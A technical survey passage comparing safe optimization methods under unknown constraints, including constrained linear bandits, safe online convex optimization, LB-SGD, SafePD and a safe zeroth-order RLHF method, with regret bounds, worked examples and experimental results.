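*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) lists the typical regret for strict safety as (1 + Δ/Γ) · d√T, where Δ is how much worse the known safe decision is than the best one, and Γ is the known safe decision's safety margin. If Δ = 1 and Γ = 0.1, the factor 1 + Δ/Γ is 11.

The optimistic choice of decision can itself be hard to compute. For a given x, the lowest cost that the ellipsoid allows is

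μ̂·x − β·‖V^(−1/2)·x‖

where μ̂ is the estimate and V is a matrix that records how much the learner has measured in each direction. The second term bends the function downwards, so it can have a local minimum at many corners of the decision space. Gangrade and Saligrama classify this step as NP-hard, and *Convex Methods for Constrained Linear Bandits* (2023) also notes that it can be NP-hard in certain cases. SafeOpt's rule of measuring the most uncertain candidate leads to a similar problem under a linear kernel. Even for linear functions, removing the grid is not enough if the selection rule stays the same.

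The usual remedy replaces the length of the vector V^(−1/2)·x with √d times its largest coordinate in absolute value. This is never smaller than the length, so the choice remains optimistic. The learner can solve 2d convex problems, one for each coordinate and sign, and keep the best answer. But the uncertainty bonus can be up to √d times too large, which raises the regret to d^(3/2)·√T.

Gangrade and Saligrama avoid solving the 2d problems by adding random noise to the estimated cost and constraints, then optimizing as if the noisy versions were true. This requires only linear programs if the known limits of the decision space are also linear. Because the resulting decision may be unsafe, the learner moves it towards the known safe decision until the confidence bounds show that it is safe. The regret is again d^(3/2)·√T, with the same dependence on the starting margin.

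Adding independent noise to each of m constraints makes the bounds grow exponentially with m. If all 2d sides of a cube are unknown, this would bring back exponential growth in d. The method therefore draws a single random vector, adds it to the estimated reward and subtracts it from every constraint. This favours the same direction in the reward and all the constraints, and the bounds then depend only logarithmically on m.

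### When the cost changes every round

In online convex optimization, the loss is a different convex function in each round, and the learner sees it only after choosing a decision. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed safe decision. The constraints stay the same in every round, and the learner measures them with noise.

*Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* introduced Safe Online Projected Gradient Descent for this problem. The learner spends the first T₀ rounds trying small random changes to a known safe decision. It then computes a certified safe set once and takes gradient steps inside it. After T₀ rounds, the error in the constraints is of order 1/√T₀, and this can add a cost in each later round. The total is roughly

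T₀ + T/√T₀

which is of order T^(2/3) when T₀ = T^(2/3).

*Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) lists this regret as d·T^(2/3), but the theorem gives at least d^(3/2)·T^(2/3). Its bound also divides by σ_ζ, the standard deviation of the random changes along each axis. Each change has length at most 1, so σ_ζ is at most 1/√d, and dividing by it adds at least a factor of √d.

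The published simulations used a square with two parameters and ran for a million rounds, the first 10,000 of them for exploration. Every decision stayed safe, and the regret eventually grew in proportion to T^(2/3). The simulations do not test how the method scales with d.

Hutchinson and colleagues remove the separate exploration phase. Their learner keeps an optimistic set of decisions that might be safe and a pessimistic set that are safe with high probability. It picks a decision from the optimistic set, then scales it towards a known safe decision at the origin until it enters the pessimistic set. Suppose the true limit along some axis is 1 and the learner estimates that it lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The learner may pick 1.2, but it plays 0.8. Measuring there improves its knowledge of the direction that looked promising.

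This reduces the regret to order d√T. The learner restarts its optimization only when the determinant of V has doubled. For a linear model, the logarithm of this determinant grows like the information gain, so the learner restarts at most about 2d·log T times.

However, the optimistic set may not be convex. The original version of the method needs either nonconvex optimization or a grid over the decision space, and neither takes polynomial time. So the method may still need a grid even when the costs are convex and the constraints are linear. The efficient version uses the same replacement as in linear bandits and divides the optimistic set into 2d convex pieces. Each round takes 2d projections, one to find the nearest point in each piece, and the regret is d^(3/2)·√T. In ten dimensions, the extra √d means about ten times as many rounds for the same average shortfall, a modest increase given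 that it avoids a grid of 10^10 points.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2025) allows much more general losses and constraints. Its learner also converts an optimistic choice into a safe one, by weighing the extra loss from a safe decision against what that decision would reveal about the constraint. In the general case, the paper solves this trade-off inefficiently, using a fine net of points over the decision space, which is effectively a grid. For a linear constraint, simple scaling works instead, and with linear losses the regret is of order d√T. With m linear constraints, the bound becomes m·d√T. This is 2d²√T if all 2d sides of a cube are unknown, whereas the bound of Hutchinson and colleagues depends only logarithmically on the number of constraints.

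The table compares the bounds for strict safety. It leaves out logarithms and treats the starting margin and the size of the decision space as fixed.

| Method | Cost | Regret | Rounds for an average shortfall of ε | Computation per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic linear bandits | fixed, linear | d√T | d²/ε² | NP-hard |
| Relaxed linear bandits | fixed, linear | d^(3/2)·√T | d³/ε² | 2d convex problems |
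| Constrained Thompson sampling | fixed, linear | d^(3/2)·√T | d³/ε² | linear programs |
| Safe Online Projected Gradient Descent | changing, convex | d^(3/2)·T^(2/3) | d^(9/2)/ε³ | one projection |
| Optimistic safety | changing, convex | d√T | d²/ε² | grid or nonconvex search |
| Optimistic safety, efficient version | changing, convex | d^(3/2)·√T | d³/ε² | 2d projections |

All of these methods need to start with enough known safe decisions to learn about the constraint. Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which the constraint has the form a·x ≤ 0 and the learner knows only that x = 0 is safe. Every measurement at 0 returns 0 plus noise, whatever a is, so the learner can never certify a second decision, even though the constraint has only d unknown numbers.

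## Safe descent with unknown nonlinear constraints

Few real constraints are linear. A drone's angular velocity, for example, does not rise in proportion to its controller gains, so measurements around the first safe gains cannot determine the whole boundary of the safe region. A learner can still move downhill safely if it knows a limit on how sharply each function can bend. In 2022, Usmanova and colleagues used this idea in LB-SGD, a method for smooth costs and constraints, convex or not. It needs neither a grid nor a Gaussian process. The number of measurements it needs grows only as d², where d is the dimension, but grows very quickly as the required accuracy becomes finer.

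### A barrier in place of the constraints

LB stands for log barrier and SGD for stochastic gradient descent, which takes repeated steps against a noisy estimate of the gradient. The learner replaces the constrained problem with a single function:

B(x) = f(x) − η·Σ log(−f_i(x))

Here −f_i(x) is the margin by which x satisfies constraint i, written α_i below. As a margin shrinks to zero, B rises to infinity. The gradient is

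∇B(x) = ∇f(x) + η·Σ ∇f_i(x)/α_i

so each constraint pushes the learner away from its boundary, and the push grows as the margin shrinks. In a convex problem with m constraints, the minimum of B costs at most m·η more than the best feasible decision. The learner therefore has to choose η roughly in proportion to the accuracy ε.

The barrier alone does not ensure safety, because a long step could jump right over it. Let M_i be a limit on how fast the gradient of f_i can change, and θ_i the slope of f_i along the step. LB-SGD keeps the length r of each step within

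r ≤ α_i / (2|θ_i| + √(α_i·M_i)) for every constraint i

With this limit, no step can use up more than half of any margin. Another limit makes sure that the step lowers the barrier function. It caps r at the length of ∇B divided by

M_B = M₀ + 10η·Σ M_i/α_i + 8η·Σ θ_i²/α_i²

where M₀ is the corresponding limit for the cost.

Take the cost f(x) = ½(x − 2)² and the constraint x² − 1 ≤ 0, so the best feasible decision is x = 1. Here M₀ = 1 and M₁ = 2. Let η = 0.1, and suppose the learner starts at x = 0.5 with noiseless measurements. The margin is 0.75 and the constraint's slope is 1, so the barrier gradient is −1.5 + 0.1/0.75 = −1.37. The safety limit on the step is 0.75/(2 + √1.5) = 0.233. M_B is 5.09, so the other limit is 1.37/5.09 = 0.269. The learner takes the shorter step, to x = 0.733. The cost falls from 1.125 to 0.803, and the margin falls to 0.463, still more than half its previous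 value.

The next step is only 0.071 long, because M_B rises steeply as the margin shrinks. The learner eventually converges to 0.912, where the gradients of the cost and the barrier cancel. The cost there is 0.592, compared with 0.5 at the boundary. With η = 0.01, it would converge to about 0.99.

An earlier version of the method used a Lipschitz constant to limit the step to α_i/(2L). In this example L = 2, so a learner at x = 0 could move only 0.25. The newer rule allows a step of 0.707 because the constraint is flat at x = 0. This step uses exactly half of the margin.

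### Gradients from values

If the learner can measure only noisy values, it has to estimate each gradient. It draws n random directions s_j of length one, measures each function at x and at x + ν·s_j, and computes

(d/n)·Σ s_j·[F(x + ν·s_j) − F(x)]/ν

where F is a noisy measurement. The factor d makes up for the small share of the gradient that a random direction captures.

The learner limits the radius ν in the same way as the step length, so every point on the small sphere also keeps at least half of each margin. The safety guarantee therefore covers all the measurements, unlike Safe Frank-Wolfe's. To allow for noise, the learner uses a low estimate of each margin and a high estimate of each slope.

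### Why accuracy is expensive

The barrier gradient divides by the margin, so noise distorts it most near the boundary, where the best decision usually lies. Usmanova and colleagues prove that every margin stays above c·η, for some constant c. At that distance, an error of size e in the measured margin changes the barrier gradient by about e/η. The gradient must be accurate to about η, so e can be at most about η². Averaging n measurements reduces noise by a factor of √n, so each step requires about 1/η⁴ measurements. Estimating gradients from values on a sphere of radius η magnifies noise by d/η, which raises the requirement to about d²/η⁴ measurements.

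A convex problem takes about 1/η² steps and a strongly convex one about 1/η. A non-convex problem takes about 1/η³, because each step is guaranteed to lower the barrier function by only about η³. Multiplying steps by measurements per step gives totals of d²/ε⁶ for convex problems, d²/ε⁵ for strongly convex ones and d²/ε⁷ for non-convex ones.

In the non-convex case, the learner is guaranteed only to reach an approximately stationary point. The proof also assumes that, from any point near the boundary, some direction leads away from all the nearby constraints at once. Convex constraints meet this condition if some decision satisfies all of them with a margin. The condition fails in a narrow corridor between two unsafe regions, because moving away from one wall brings the learner closer to the other.

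The constant c hides another dependence on dimension. It equals

c = ½·(l / (4L(2m + 1)))^m

where l measures how directly the learner can move away from the nearby constraints. With one constraint and l = L, c is 1/24. With 20 constraints, the number of sides of a ten-dimensional cube, it is below 10^−44, and the number of measurements per step grows as 1/c⁴. The d² rate therefore holds only if the number of constraints stays fixed as d grows.

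This exponential factor may come from the proof, which shows that the product of the small margins does not fall. The proof therefore has to allow for one margin becoming tiny while the others grow. For convex problems, Usmanova and colleagues prove that the margin at the barrier function's minimum shrinks no faster than 1/m.

### A lower bound for convex functions

No method can avoid the factor d² for convex functions in general. Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, considered a learner that minimizes a smooth, strongly convex function from noisy values, with no safety constraints. For any strategy, there is a function on which the expected error after T measurements is at least

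0.004·min(1, d/√T)

For small ε, the number of measurements must therefore grow at least as d²/ε².

The proof uses functions whose minimum lies a small distance μ to one side of zero along each axis. A learner that picks the wrong side on a fixed share of the d axes has an error of about d·μ², so an error of ε corresponds to μ² = ε/d. Shamir designed the functions so that switching sides on one axis changes the value by at most about μ², wherever the learner measures. Detecting a change this small through the noise takes about 1/μ⁴ measurements, which is d²/ε².

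A learner needs only about d²/ε measurements when the function is quadratic, because two candidate quadratics differ more at points far from their minima, and the learner can measure there. But Shamir's method requires either that the minimum lie well inside the domain or that the learner be allowed to measure slightly outside the domain. A safe learner meets neither condition when its best decision is on an unknown boundary.

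### The methods side by side

Usmanova and colleagues compare LB-SGD with earlier methods, including those of Bach and Perchet (2016) for convex costs and Balasubramanian and Ghadimi (2018) for non-convex costs. Both of these methods need to know the constraints. The table gives the main entries for learners that measure only values, without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Cost | Constraints | Measurements | Computation |
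|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir's lower bound | convex | known | d²/ε² | – |
| Bach and Perchet | strongly convex | known | d²/ε² | projections |
| Bach and Perchet | convex | known | d²/ε³ | projections |
| Balasubramanian and Ghadimi | non-convex | known | d/ε⁴ | 1/ε² linear programs |
| Safe Frank-Wolfe | convex | unknown, linear | d³/ε³ | 1/ε² linear programs |
| Reliable Frank-Wolfe | convex or non-convex | unknown, linear | d²/ε⁴ | 1/ε² linear programs |
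| SafeOpt | non-convex | unknown | γ/ε² | γ/ε² nonlinear programs |
| LB-SGD | strongly convex | unknown | d²/ε⁵ | 1/ε gradient steps |
| LB-SGD | convex | unknown | d²/ε⁶ | 1/ε² gradient steps |
| LB-SGD | non-convex | unknown | d²/ε⁷ | 1/ε³ gradient steps |

(The published table gives 1/ε² steps for strongly convex costs, but the theorem gives 1/ε.)

SafeOpt's entry omits the reachable-set factor in SafeOpt's theorem, and the whole-run argument justifies this omission. It also omits β², which grows with γ, so γ²/ε² would be more accurate. SafeOpt searches for the best reachable decision, while LB-SGD may stop at a poor stationary point on a non-convex problem.

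For both kinds of convex objective, the upper bound on the number of measurements LB-SGD needs is 1/ε³ times the bound for Bach and Perchet's method, or a thousand times as large at ε = 0.1. Usmanova and colleagues attribute this gap to the safety requirement. They know of no lower bound for convex problems with unknown constraints, so a better method might reduce the gap.

The extra measurements do seem to come from not knowing the constraints. *Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints* (2026) gives methods for a known convex constraint set and proves that constraints do not worsen the convergence rate. With value feedback, the methods need about d/(δ·ε³) measurements, where δ is an additional accuracy parameter in a different definition of a stationary point.

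### When a grid becomes larger

At ε = 0.1, a grid with ten values per axis has far fewer points in low dimensions than LB-SGD needs measurements for a convex problem, again ignoring constants.

| Dimension d | Grid points, 10^d | d²/ε⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4 million |
| 6 | 1 million | 36 million |
| 7 | 10 million | 49 million |
| 8 | 100 million | 64 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | 100 million |
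| 20 | 10^20 | 400 million |

With the rate for convex costs, safe descent needs fewer measurements than there are grid points from d = 8 onwards. The threshold would be d = 9 with the rate for non-convex costs and d = 7 with the rate for strongly convex costs. For a safe method that matched Shamir's lower bound, it would be d = 3.

These numbers have different units. The computer has to evaluate its model at every grid point, but SafeOpt measures very few of them. The drone needed 30 flights, whereas four million flights of five seconds each would take 231 days.

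Even in two dimensions, LB-SGD can need less computation than SafeOpt, although LB-SGD's guarantee requires far more experiments. LB-SGD performs roughly d operations per measurement, for a total of 8 million in two dimensions. A SafeOpt run with 100 measurements takes about 34 million operations on a grid of only 100 points when it computes uncertainties by the direct formula. In eight dimensions, the totals are about 500 million for LB-SGD and 34 trillion for SafeOpt.

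### Tests against SafeOpt and LineBO

In practice, LB-SGD can work with far fewer measurements than its guarantee requires. Usmanova and colleagues tested it on a convex problem with d = 2, 3 and 4 parameters. The objective was the squared distance to (2, …, 2), divided by 4d, and each parameter had to stay between −1/√d and 1/√d. The optimum is a corner where d constraints are active, which makes this a harder test of the constraints than the 2019 experiment on the cube. The learners did not know that the constraints were linear.

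SafeOpt itself ran only in two dimensions, and its particle-swarm version replaced it in three and four. LineBO ran in its safe form, SafeLineBO. Averaged over ten runs, LB-SGD needed notably fewer measurements than both rivals in four dimensions. It was also much faster:

| Average run time in seconds | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt or its swarm version | 4.3 | 114 | 213 |
| LineBO | 8.2 | 18 | 41 |
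| LB-SGD | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001, which suits LB-SGD because the leading term of its bound is proportional to the noise variance. That term is a million times smaller than it would be with a standard deviation of 1. The learner took only one or two measurements of each kind per step, far fewer than d²/ε⁴.

The non-convex test used a version of the Rosenbrock function, a standard benchmark with a curved valley. The decision had to lie inside two balls, one with radius 0.1 around the origin and one with radius 0.2 around (−0.05, …, −0.05). In two to four dimensions, the smaller ball lies inside the larger one, so only the smaller ball constrains the answer. In four dimensions, LB-SGD did better than the swarm version of SafeOpt and about as well as LineBO. Its runs took about 0.3 seconds, compared with 13 for LineBO and 63 for the swarm version.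 Usmanova and colleagues plot accuracy and constraint values for these tests but tabulate only the run times. They conclude that LB-SGD keeps its decisions feasible with high probability.

The experiments on larger problems compared LB-SGD only with LineBO. The function to minimize was an upside-down bell curve, and the safe region was an ellipsoid with the best decision on its boundary. With 20 parameters and the same number of measurements, LB-SGD took 2.7 seconds and LineBO took 1,038 seconds. LineBO also had difficulty getting close to the best decision.

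LineBO can get stuck here even though the safe region is convex. Near the best decision, lowering the objective and staying safe require almost opposite movements. In two dimensions, suppose the direction of steepest descent is 10 degrees from pointing straight out of the safe region. Then only one in 18 random lines contains nearby decisions that are both safe and better. LB-SGD avoids this because its barrier turns it away before it reaches the boundary. When Usmanova and colleagues enlarged the ellipsoid so that the constraint no longer mattered, LineBO could again be very efficient.

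### A robot controller with 588,400 parameters

Usmanova and colleagues also applied LB-SGD to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards. In the simulated Safety Gym tasks, a robot uses images from its own viewpoint to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. They combined LB-SGD with LAMBDA, an existing method that learns a model of the robot's surroundings and uses simulated experience to train a neural network with about 588,400 parameters.

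Each controller first trained on an easy task with a large goal area, which gave it a safe starting point for a harder task with a smaller goal. The experiment used three types of robot, with five random seeds each. After the switch to the harder task, LB-SGD kept the safety cost within its limit. The original version of LAMBDA, which adjusts a penalty for unsafe behaviour as it learns, broke the limit at first because it had to learn a new penalty. LB-SGD's final controllers were slightly worse at reaching the goal.

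This is impressive for a problem of this size, but it does not test the d² rate, because LAMBDA calculates gradients from its learned model. The convex rate implies that a learner that could only measure values would need about 3 × 10^17 measurements at ε = 0.1. The model's errors also break the assumptions behind the safety proof. The constraint limits the expected cost of a run, so a controller that satisfies it may still hit an obstacle occasionally.

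### Lowering a price on danger

Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint*, avoid dividing by the margin. Their method, SafePD, minimizes

f(x) + λ·g(x)

where g is the constraint function and λ is a price on approaching its boundary. Ordinary primal-dual methods also adjust such a price, but they may try unsafe decisions until it is high enough. SafePD starts with a price so high that any decision with a lower total than the starting point must be safe. It then lowers the price gradually, and the best decision for each new price moves towards the boundary.

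In the earlier example, with cost ½(x − 2)² and constraint x² − 1 ≤ 0, the best decision for a given multiplier λ is x = 2/(1 + 2λ). At λ = 1.5 it is 0.5, at λ = 0.5 it is exactly 1, and at λ = 0 it is 2, which is unsafe. SafePD lowers λ by μ·α/(8L²), where α is the current margin and μ is the least curvature of the cost. Starting from λ = 1.5, with μ = 1 and L = 2, this lowers λ to 1.477 and moves the best decision to 0.506. The learner searches for this new decision inside a ball that the Lipschitz rule certifies as safe, so every measurement it takes is safe.

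These steps are short, but for a strongly convex cost the number of price changes grows only as log(1/ε). The learner also needs to know the margin only to within about ε, whereas LB-SGD needs to know it to within ε². For a convex cost that is not strongly convex, SafePD adds a small quadratic term, and for non-convex functions it solves a series of strongly convex problems. Usmanova and Levy give the following measurement counts for a learner that can measure noisy gradients.

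| Functions | LB-SGD | SafePD, one constraint | SafePD, several constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 1/ε⁵ | 1/ε² | 1/ε³ |
| Convex | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁵ |
| Non-convex | 1/ε⁷ | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁷ |

At ε = 0.1, the improvement for a convex problem with one constraint is a factor of 100. To handle several constraints, SafePD replaces them with a smoothed version of their maximum, which worsens the rate by a factor of 1/ε. The stated rates do not include d. If the learner could observe only function values, it would have to estimate gradients from differences, which would probably add a factor of d² and further powers of 1/ε.

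The experiments are small. On a strongly convex problem with two parameters, SafePD was clearly better than LB-SGD when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and its results varied less between runs. It had no such advantage when the noise was ten times smaller.

### Barrier methods in 2026

*Logarithmic Barrier Functions for Practically Safe Extremum Seeking Control* (2026) applies barrier methods to controllers that keep adjusting a setting while a machine runs. In a simulation with one parameter, the barrier method stopped just short of the boundary, while another safety method crossed it slightly. *Zeroth-Order Constrained Optimization from a Control Perspective via Feedback Linearization* (2025) takes a different approach to unknown non-convex constraints and also handles equality constraints. A log barrier cannot handle equalities, because a decision that satisfies one has no margin.

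*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts LB-SGD to training on people's judgments. The learner is told only which of two responses people prefer and whether they consider a response acceptable, never a numerical score. Every version of the system it tries must be safe on average, including the slightly altered versions it uses to estimate gradients.

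The method measures margins and gradients separately. Margins have to be accurate to ε², but the learner can measure them without altering the system, so their cost does not depend on d. Gradients only have to be accurate to ε. The learner also gives both versions of the system the same random seed, so that their responses differ less by chance. This is easy with a language model but impossible with two drone flights. The total is about

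1/ε⁶ + d³/ε⁵ sampled responses and 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷ judgments

Chen and colleagues describe the leading terms as independent of the dimension d. These terms dominate as ε shrinks with d fixed, but at ε = 0.1 the terms containing d are already larger in three dimensions. The smallest guaranteed margin still shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints.

In a synthetic test with 18 parameters and three constraints, the new method never violated a constraint. A primal-dual method achieved a higher reward, but about two thirds of the policies it passed through were unsafe. The second experiment used a language model with three billion parameters, but only an eight-parameter adapter was trained. Over three runs, the new method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 without producing an unsafe version. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its versions failed the safety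 test. Each run used roughly 157 million simulated judgments, far more than people could provide.
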